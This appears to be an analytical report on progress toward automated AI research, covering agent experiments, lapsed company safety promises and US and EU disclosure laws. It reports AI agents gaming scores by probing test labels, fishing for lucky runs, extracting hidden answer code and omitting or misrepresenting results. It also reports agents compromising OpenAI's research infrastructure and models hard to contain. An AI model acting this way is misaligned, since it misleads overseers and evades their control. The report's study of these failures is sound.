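Each term is a test score, and the ceiling is the student's score when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% right has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the authors scored 0.23 on this scale by tuning four published methods, and nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days. Together, the agents worked about seven times the hours two people would work in seven eight-hour days, but they cost only $22 an hour.

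People chose the problem and also gave each agent a different research direction to start with. When nine agents started without directions, they soon settled on a few approaches, made slower progress and finished with a lower score.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked and see the score each time, which let them keep versions that had done well by luck. Some agents also cheated in ways the authors had not foreseen. They changed one answer at a time to learn from the score which label was correct, and on coding problems they ran the programs to see which worked instead of learning from the teacher.

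The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. But when the team tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the gain was only half a point, which could have been chance. The team suspects it applied the method badly.

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) guarded against some of these problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each kind in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write a short paper describing a training method, train the model for about half an hour and see its score. The agents never saw the test questions. The score combined several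 tests, and a method scored zero unless it improved the result on every test, which made it hard to score well by exploiting a quirk of a single one.

For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents didn't know about. The gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

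For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for reducing seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, which suggests that untested ideas often fail, whether they come from people or AI.

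Chen and colleagues also started some agents from a human idea, and these did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Human directions had helped a great deal in April, but mainly by keeping nine agents from all trying the same thing. The August ideas only gave the agents a starting point, and those agents had already surveyed the literature.

The August experiment is also better evidence about large models. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the trained model scored close to the released model on the ten failures. It could still have been worse than the released model in ways that nobody measured.

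### Matching a human invention

A clear score doesn't guarantee that AI agents will succeed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way to refine a trained model. The standard was SDPO, a method from a recent paper that the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

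Fable 5's method produced no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, but this falls to 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Even this small gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol copied.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so this raises the reported score even if the method is useless. If the variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up.

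Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a partial copy of SDPO that it didn't credit. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. The agents therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

Agents probably did worse here than in August because the standard was higher. The safety researchers' ideas were untested, while SDPO was a published success, and researchers publish only a small selection of what they try.

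### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also spoiled METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

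| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheated tasks are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its 50% horizon would therefore be shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two. Sol had cheated on several of the longest tasks, so METR had little evidence of how well it could do them without cheating.

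The lowest figure is the most relevant to research, where there is usually no hidden answer to find. But it may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research or reach the Critical level in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research. This reasoning depends on those models also being unable to fully automate AI research, so it becomes less reassuring as the best models improve. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

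METR has since tried a measure that doesn't depend on long tasks. In its pilot study from November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain between AI generations, but METR chose the task and a person worked throughout.

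### Research without a score

Much of a researcher's work has no score to guide it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers could judge the results because they had spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

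One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when tabular data has drifted from a model's usual inputs. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on AI models and a separate budget for GPUs. People wrote each question without suggesting an approach. During the project, they fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite.

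The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on data drift 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, and unclear writing.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled the original authors' hypotheses.

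Both agents went wrong after their first experiments gave poor results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches in 14 hours and rejected them all on weak evidence. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

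Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft, often for the same reasons as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't question their basic approach. The reviewer had listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Because both papers were bad, nobody knows whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

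Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents reported their negative results honestly. A possible reason is that they had no numerical score to inflate.

Two papers are a small sample, and the judges had already answered the question in their own way and knew that AI had written the work. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. One could also object that the agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. To check whether the choice of model or software explained the failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-drift project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol found better data, but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and still made no original contribution.

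### Choosing between ideas

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests models' research judgment separately from their ability to carry out a project. Models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety experiments, and their choices are compared with labels from experienced researchers, who scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses only the 92 pairs for which the researchers reported strong confidence in their labels. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model agreed 60% of the time.

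Random guessing would score at least 60% on 92 pairs about 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several models would do so by luck is higher. The result is therefore only weak evidence that any model had useful judgment. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), a rerun from November, found two newer models near chance and one below it. A score slightly below chance means little on so few pairs, but the rerun showed no sign of improvement.

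A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had used little computing and couldn't search the web. Agreement with experts also doesn't show that a model is right, since the experts could be wrong about which experiment would teach them more. Anthropic's test of research decisions avoided this problem by letting the judge see how each session turned out.

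Results from political science show a similar split. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also mention a much more favourable analysis, which concluded that AI's ability to direct its own research is doubling every three months and already exceeds that of human experts. Estimates of AI's research taste therefore depend heavily on the test.

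Epoch AI's tests on its own work cover both planning and execution. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set an employee. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models, which would have misled a supervisor who read only the conclusion.

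In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system that must decide when its work is finished.

The averages leave out some of AI's successes, because Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work.

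### Why AI research is harder to grade than mathematics

AI has done original work in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits that model with helping to solve long-standing problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a computer checked their proof. These results make it hard to argue that AI can't have any new ideas.

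A computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language, so an agent can try thousands of approaches and identify any that work. This checking doesn't show where the idea for a proof came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

In AI research, it is hard to be sure that a result is even correct. A new training method may do well because of a lucky run or a quirk of the test, and may stop working on a larger model. Checking it requires more training runs, which take time and money. Being good at mathematics also doesn't guarantee that a model is good at the practical work. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but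 trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

People also disagree about which correct results are worth having. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A company could therefore submit many weak AI-written papers and report only the one that was accepted. Sakana AI disclosed that it submitted three AI-written papers to a conference workshop in 2025 and that one scored above the acceptance threshold.

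### Which parts of the 2028 goal have support

OpenAI's original goal for March 2028 was a system that autonomously delivers larger research projects. The table compares the main experiments by what people still supplied, who judged the work and how well the AI did.

| Experiment | What people supplied | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Problem, score and starting directions | Automatic score | Far above the human baseline |
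| Chen and colleagues | Problems and tests | Automatic score, including a hidden test | Above one-shot human ideas |
| Owen and Bye | Problem, score and a strong starting method | Comparison with a published method | At most 15% of its gain, after adjustment |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Research question | Authors of papers on the same question | Two rejections |
| Baig and colleagues | Pairs of proposals | Agreement with experts | Little better than chance |
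| Hong | Tasks from Epoch AI's work | Epoch AI's standard for employees | No model met it on any task |

These results partly support the claim that agents can work "autonomously". Agents can handle the practical side of a project for about a week with very little help, and can find better methods than people have when someone gives them a reliable way to score their results. The evidence for "delivering" is much weaker, because the agents often couldn't tell a promising approach from a dead end, and some misreported their findings. None of the experiments tested projects that keep an agent busy for months, so "larger" remains mostly untested.

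Most of these experiments used models that have since been replaced. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues note, and this may help explain its failure in InnovationEval. Owen and Bye expect little from today's models but point out that these models score far better than those from a year earlier would have. OpenAI still has fifteen months, so the failures are not good evidence that it will miss its date.

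How much agents' poor judgment matters depends on how much of AI research can be usefully scored, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If Clark is right that the field mostly advances through unglamorous engineering, agents could speed it up greatly while people still choose the problems. Progress would then be fastest in areas such as computing efficiency, where it is easy to measure whether a program runs faster, and could be much slower in alignment, where success is harder to measure. Making training cheaper would therefore meet only part of OpenAI's description of its automated researcher, which also includes alignment.

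## Earlier promises by AI companies, and what became of them

OpenAI had promised an automated researcher once before. In July 2023 it said it would build one to work on alignment and pledged a fifth of its computing power to the effort. Ten months later it disbanded the team responsible. AI companies have also made many promises about safety, to the public and to governments, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

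### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made the 2023 promise in *Introducing Superalignment*. It was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which it thought could arrive within the decade. At the time, companies aligned their models largely by having people judge the models' answers, and OpenAI expected this to stop working once models became too capable for people to supervise. It therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step.

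The automated researcher would itself have to be trustworthy. OpenAI planned to train it with help from other AI systems, which would assess work that people found hard to evaluate. Staff would then run automated searches for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside the model. They would test these checks by deliberately training some misaligned models and seeing whether the checks detected them.

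OpenAI gave itself until July 2027, four years, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and said it was "not guaranteed to succeed". That deadline has not yet passed. OpenAI gave no separate date for the automated researcher, although the plan depended on having one well before the deadline. It also promised to give the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". According to a footnote, solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that OpenAI had solved it. A community is a vague choice of judge, but OpenAI chose no outside judge for its 2026 and 2028 goals.

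The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its managers routinely refused the team's requests for more computing power between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

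The team did produce some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, the problem that Anthropic's agents worked on in 2026. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI also never told the team how to count the 20%. Kahn's source described several possible readings. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 GPUs by July 2023, the team could have expected 20,000 GPUs every year, 5,000 every year, or perhaps 2,000 a year for three years and 14,000 in the fourth. In later magazine reporting, four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. A share that small would break the promise under the first two readings, but under the third, OpenAI could still have been on schedule to keep it when it disbanded the team.

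The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the words "to date" fixed the amount at the level of July 2023. Many people understood the promise as a fifth of everything OpenAI had. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 5% of the 2023 level would be less than 0.2% of the total by the fourth year.

In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI, in a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, what steps it was taking to keep the promise. If it did not plan to keep it, they asked what percentage it was devoting to safety research instead. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI promised in its reply to keep allocating 20% to safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI also said the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. It did not say how much it had devoted so far.

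OpenAI's answer is partly right. In 2023 it wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so the computing power was never for the Superalignment team alone. But it promised the 20% to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which it described as additional to its work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI now counts all its safety research toward the 20%, it has made the promise much easier to keep. Outsiders can't tell whether it has kept even the easier promise, because it has published no accounts of how it used the computing power.

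OpenAI intends its 2028 system to advance alignment as well as deep learning. In 2023, it announced a share of its computing power for alignment, but it has not announced one as part of the 2028 goal.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a capability threshold before the company had the right safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026.

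Its main argument, as Williams and Freund summarise it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the risk depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic paused for a year while its closest rival carried on, the rival would soon have the most advanced models. The world would still face the danger, with a less careful company in the lead, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research at the frontier. If all the leading companies paused together, the risk would fall. Each company may therefore be willing to pause with the others but not alone, which is a collective action problem.

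This argument depends on Anthropic's presence at the frontier making AI development safer. If Anthropic mainly gives its rivals another reason to hurry, a pause could help even if nobody joined it. Any leading company could use the same argument, and each one that does makes a joint pause less likely. Williams and Freund, who write for GovAI, accept that the problem is real but conclude that Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, since only governments could make everyone stop.

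Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons that are more useful for learning how to write a promise. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but some models came close to a threshold and no one was sure whether they had crossed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

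The policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model was still below a threshold, since declaring that it had crossed one could force the company to stop work. Some of the later safeguards might have been impossible for Anthropic to build alone. The company cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, "currently not possible".

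Anthropic kept the safeguards that its policy had described in detail and that it had already built. They were aimed mainly at people with modest resources who wanted help making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated them in May 2025, found the cost reasonable, and still commits to them whatever its competitors do. It had left the safeguards for more advanced models largely undefined, and it withdrew its open-ended promise to stop without ever having invoked it.

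In online discussions, some critics complained that they had relied on the promise when making career decisions, and that Anthropic staff had described the policy to them as truly binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, but wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

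The earlier policy contained an escape clause in a footnote. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anyone who read the footnote could have known the promise was conditional, but Williams and Freund point out that many people evidently thought it was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

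They were unhappy with the change at first, then came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow. But releasing a model in breach of a famous promise would have caused a scandal, and fear of that may have kept Anthropic more careful. A real pause might also have convinced governments that the danger was serious. Karnofsky instead expected a pause to make the company look alarmist and to make it easier for its rivals to raise money and hire.

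The revision also removed a safeguard specific to automated research. Anthropic had promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It now recommends that the whole industry make a similar case at a higher threshold, but does not commit to making one itself.

Anthropic replaced the pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It calls them goals "that we will openly grade our progress towards", not "hard commitments", and has already marked some as achieved. Some grades would be easier for an outsider to check than others. One goal is to launch ambitious research projects on information security, which Anthropic could achieve just by starting them. Another is to develop a way of finding flaws in its systems that outperforms the hundreds of people in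 its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. An outsider would need data from Anthropic to check whether it had met that goal.

In the roadmap, Anthropic also says it wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. This would help people monitor automated research, since they could later use the records to check what Anthropic's AI researchers did and who approved it. Still, a company that chooses goals it expects to reach and then grades itself will probably report a good record, and OpenAI had the same freedom when it judged its research intern.

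### Commitments to governments

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them the next year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four.

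A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Wang and colleagues gave a point only if they found enough public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. This matters especially for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to reveal their defences in full, but each of the three security measures in the study was disclosed by at least one company, so the others could probably have said more.

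Companies did best on commitments that also served their business. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. They did much worse on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, averaging 34%, and none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-made audio and images, is misleading because many of the companies didn't make models that produce audio or images and got the points automatically.

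OpenAI's top score also shows how easily a company can satisfy a vague commitment. It received the point for advancing AI safety research even though the dispute over Superalignment's computing power was already public. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company had also acted inconsistently with them, because the White House had not said how much research was enough. They did not give OpenAI the point for empowering trust and safety teams. Two of them scored every question separately and disagreed on 24% of the answers before discussing them, partly because the commitments were ambiguous.

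According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twenty companies signed a set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to name the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

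By March 2025, twelve signatories had published the safety policies they had promised, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The November paper on China also counted eight signatories that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese companies.

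It was easy to check whether a company had published a framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them. The paper compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and a company that copied the best practice from each of the others would still have scored only 54%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and dropped its promise to pause less than three months later.

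### OpenAI's pause in 2026

OpenAI slowed some of its work in July 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used to run training environments. It soon restored the service with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, while staff strengthened the environments and extended their monitoring.

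During the pause, OpenAI still used computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, the group that includes GPT-6 Astra. It says most of this was meant to test safety and security improvements. That exception is sensible, because staff need to run a repaired system to know whether the repair works. But an outsider who saw only that the chips were busy couldn't tell a safety test from ordinary training. To verify the pause, they would need to know the purpose of each job, and OpenAI labels the jobs itself.

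On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have reached its safety framework's Critical level for hacking. It then required staff to run the model in more secure research environments. Over the next week, the number of GPUs used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the number used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed. The table shows what happened to every 1,000 GPUs.

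| Models | Before the limits | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| All others | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

OpenAI therefore cut work on its most worrying models by more than half, but its total computing use fell by only about 2%. That drop would probably have been too small to notice in its data centres' electricity use. People who heard only about the limits on Astra might have thought that OpenAI's research had slowed sharply.

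Moving the chips to other models didn't break OpenAI's promise. The evidence of dangerous hacking ability was about Astra, so it made sense to restrict Astra. But restricting one model would do much less to keep AI research as a whole from moving too fast for people to control. Researchers could improve a training method on an older model and later apply it to the restricted one. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover what companies do with computing power that new controls free up. It deserves credit for publishing figures that make its own limits look less effective.

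The pause is some evidence that OpenAI will make sacrifices for safety. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do if the sacrifice were much larger, because the pause lasted only two weeks and followed a security failure that OpenAI had to fix anyway. The August limits are more encouraging in one respect, since OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence before it was sure that Astra was dangerous.

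### What "slow or stop" leaves open

OpenAI said the July pause kept its promise about slowing or stopping "development or deployment". The "or" between "development" and "deployment" matters for automated research because OpenAI could decide not to release a model, keep using it to develop the next one, and still claim to have kept its word.

Willison noted that Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* appeared on the same day as that promise. In it, Pachocki argues that OpenAI must pursue recursive self-improvement to remain at the frontier, which is close to the reasoning Anthropic used when it dropped its pause. If falling behind is unacceptable, a long slowdown becomes hard to justify unless other companies slow down too.

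Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that by November, many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

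Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Doing so would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the models could still speed up AI research and might escape. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The report also shows why it matters who decides that a risk is unacceptable. An employee may think training should already have stopped, but OpenAI's promise takes effect only when the company agrees.

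### Which promises last

The table compares these promises with OpenAI's goal for 2028. A judge here means whoever decides whether the company has kept its word.

| Promise | Number | Date | Judge | Penalty | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment computing power, 2023 | 20% of what it had secured | Over four years | None named | None | Insiders say the team never came close; OpenAI says it upholds the promise |
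| OpenAI's plan to solve superintelligence alignment, 2023 | None | July 2027 | Machine learning and safety community | None | Team disbanded in 2024 |
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | None | None named | None | Average of about 53% on public evidence |
| Seoul safety frameworks, 2024 | One per company | February 2025 | None named | None | 12 of 20 published by March 2025 |
| Anthropic's pause, 2023 | Depended on the threshold | When a model reached it | Anthropic | None | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
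| Anthropic's roadmap, 2026 | For some goals | Coming months and years | Anthropic | None | Some goals marked achieved |
| OpenAI's promise to slow or stop, 2026 | None | None | OpenAI | None | Two-week pause, then limits on one class of model |
| OpenAI's automated researcher, 2025 | None | March 2028 | None named | None | OpenAI reports strong progress |

None of the companies set a penalty for breaking its word, so we can't tell from these cases whether a penalty would have helped. OpenAI still lost researchers and received bad publicity over Superalignment, and some people stopped trusting Anthropic's commitments. But these consequences came after the decisions, and evidently neither company thought them serious enough to choose differently.

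Including a number in a promise makes a failure easier to see, although the Superalignment case shows that it doesn't guarantee the company will keep the promise. Kahn's sources could say that the team had received far less than 20%. If OpenAI had promised only "substantial" computing power, the sources would have had no figure to compare the team's budget with. A deadline also makes a failure easier to see. Soon after the deadline for safety frameworks, METR could list the companies that didn't have one, whereas nobody can say when the White House commitments fell due.

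The promises that lasted mostly required little sacrifice or were good for business. Anthropic kept safeguards that it could maintain on its own, and every company in the White House study described what its models could do. The promises that failed or disappeared would have required a company to divert scarce chips from other work or to stop while its rivals continued. There are too few cases to separate the effect of sacrifice from that of other factors, and the promises that required less were often written more clearly. Still, the difference in sacrifice would explain why Anthropic kept one part of its policy for years and abandoned another.

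If this pattern holds, OpenAI is more likely to keep working towards its automated researcher than to stop when the work becomes dangerous. The system would help OpenAI compete, so the company has a strong reason to build it even without a promise, and slowing down would help its competitors. Outsiders should therefore pay more attention to the safety conditions than to the date.

OpenAI could make those conditions firmer by deciding in advance what would trigger a slowdown and how large it would be. For example, it could promise to halve the computing power it uses for reinforcement learning across all its models within two days of any agent breaking out of a test environment. The cut would last two weeks, or longer if an outside reviewer had not yet confirmed that the problem was fixed. If OpenAI were using 1,000 GPUs for reinforcement learning, it would have to go down to 500, and moving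 chips from one model to another wouldn't count as a reduction.

Such a rule could repeat one of the problems Anthropic found, because staff might avoid calling an incident a breakout if they knew it would halve their computing power. So an outside reviewer would need to see the incident logs as well as the repairs. The rule would also sometimes slow OpenAI down for a minor fault. But a two-week cut would set the company back much less than an indefinite pause, so it would have less reason to hide an incident or abandon the promise when a rival was close behind.

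## What AI disclosure laws require, and whether they reach automated research

OpenAI set no penalty for breaking its promise to slow or stop, but some laws penalise AI developers that break their own published safety rules or mislead people about catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

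Under the state laws, a developer that built an automated researcher and used it only inside the company would have to send officials confidential summaries of any assessment it made of catastrophic risks from that use, and report certain serious incidents. It would not have to tell anyone that it had built an automated researcher. Lawyers disagree about how far EU law applies to research inside a company.

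### What the state laws require

The three state laws share so much of their wording that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. They apply to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on large developers, meaning those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Recursive Superintelligence had no product in May 2026, so most of the duties would not apply to it until its annual revenue passed that threshold, however capable its automated researcher was.

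SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company identifies models that could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. The company chooses the safeguards and can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore doesn't stop a company from withdrawing a safety promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

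When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) impose the same basic duties as SB 53 and differ from it mainly in the details below.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
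|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle serious risks | None | For staff who handle serious risks |
| Yearly independent audit | None | None | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

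Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. They are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any developer that counts as large. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement. The statement has to include little beyond the company's addresses, main owners and contact details, though officials can ask for more.

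### Whether automated research counts as a catastrophic risk

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
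- evading the control of its developer or user.

This list includes loss of control but not automated AI research. If a system made research ten times faster and always followed instructions, the speed alone would not be a catastrophic risk under these laws. A company could treat automated research as a step towards loss of control and set a threshold for it in its framework, but the laws don't require it to.

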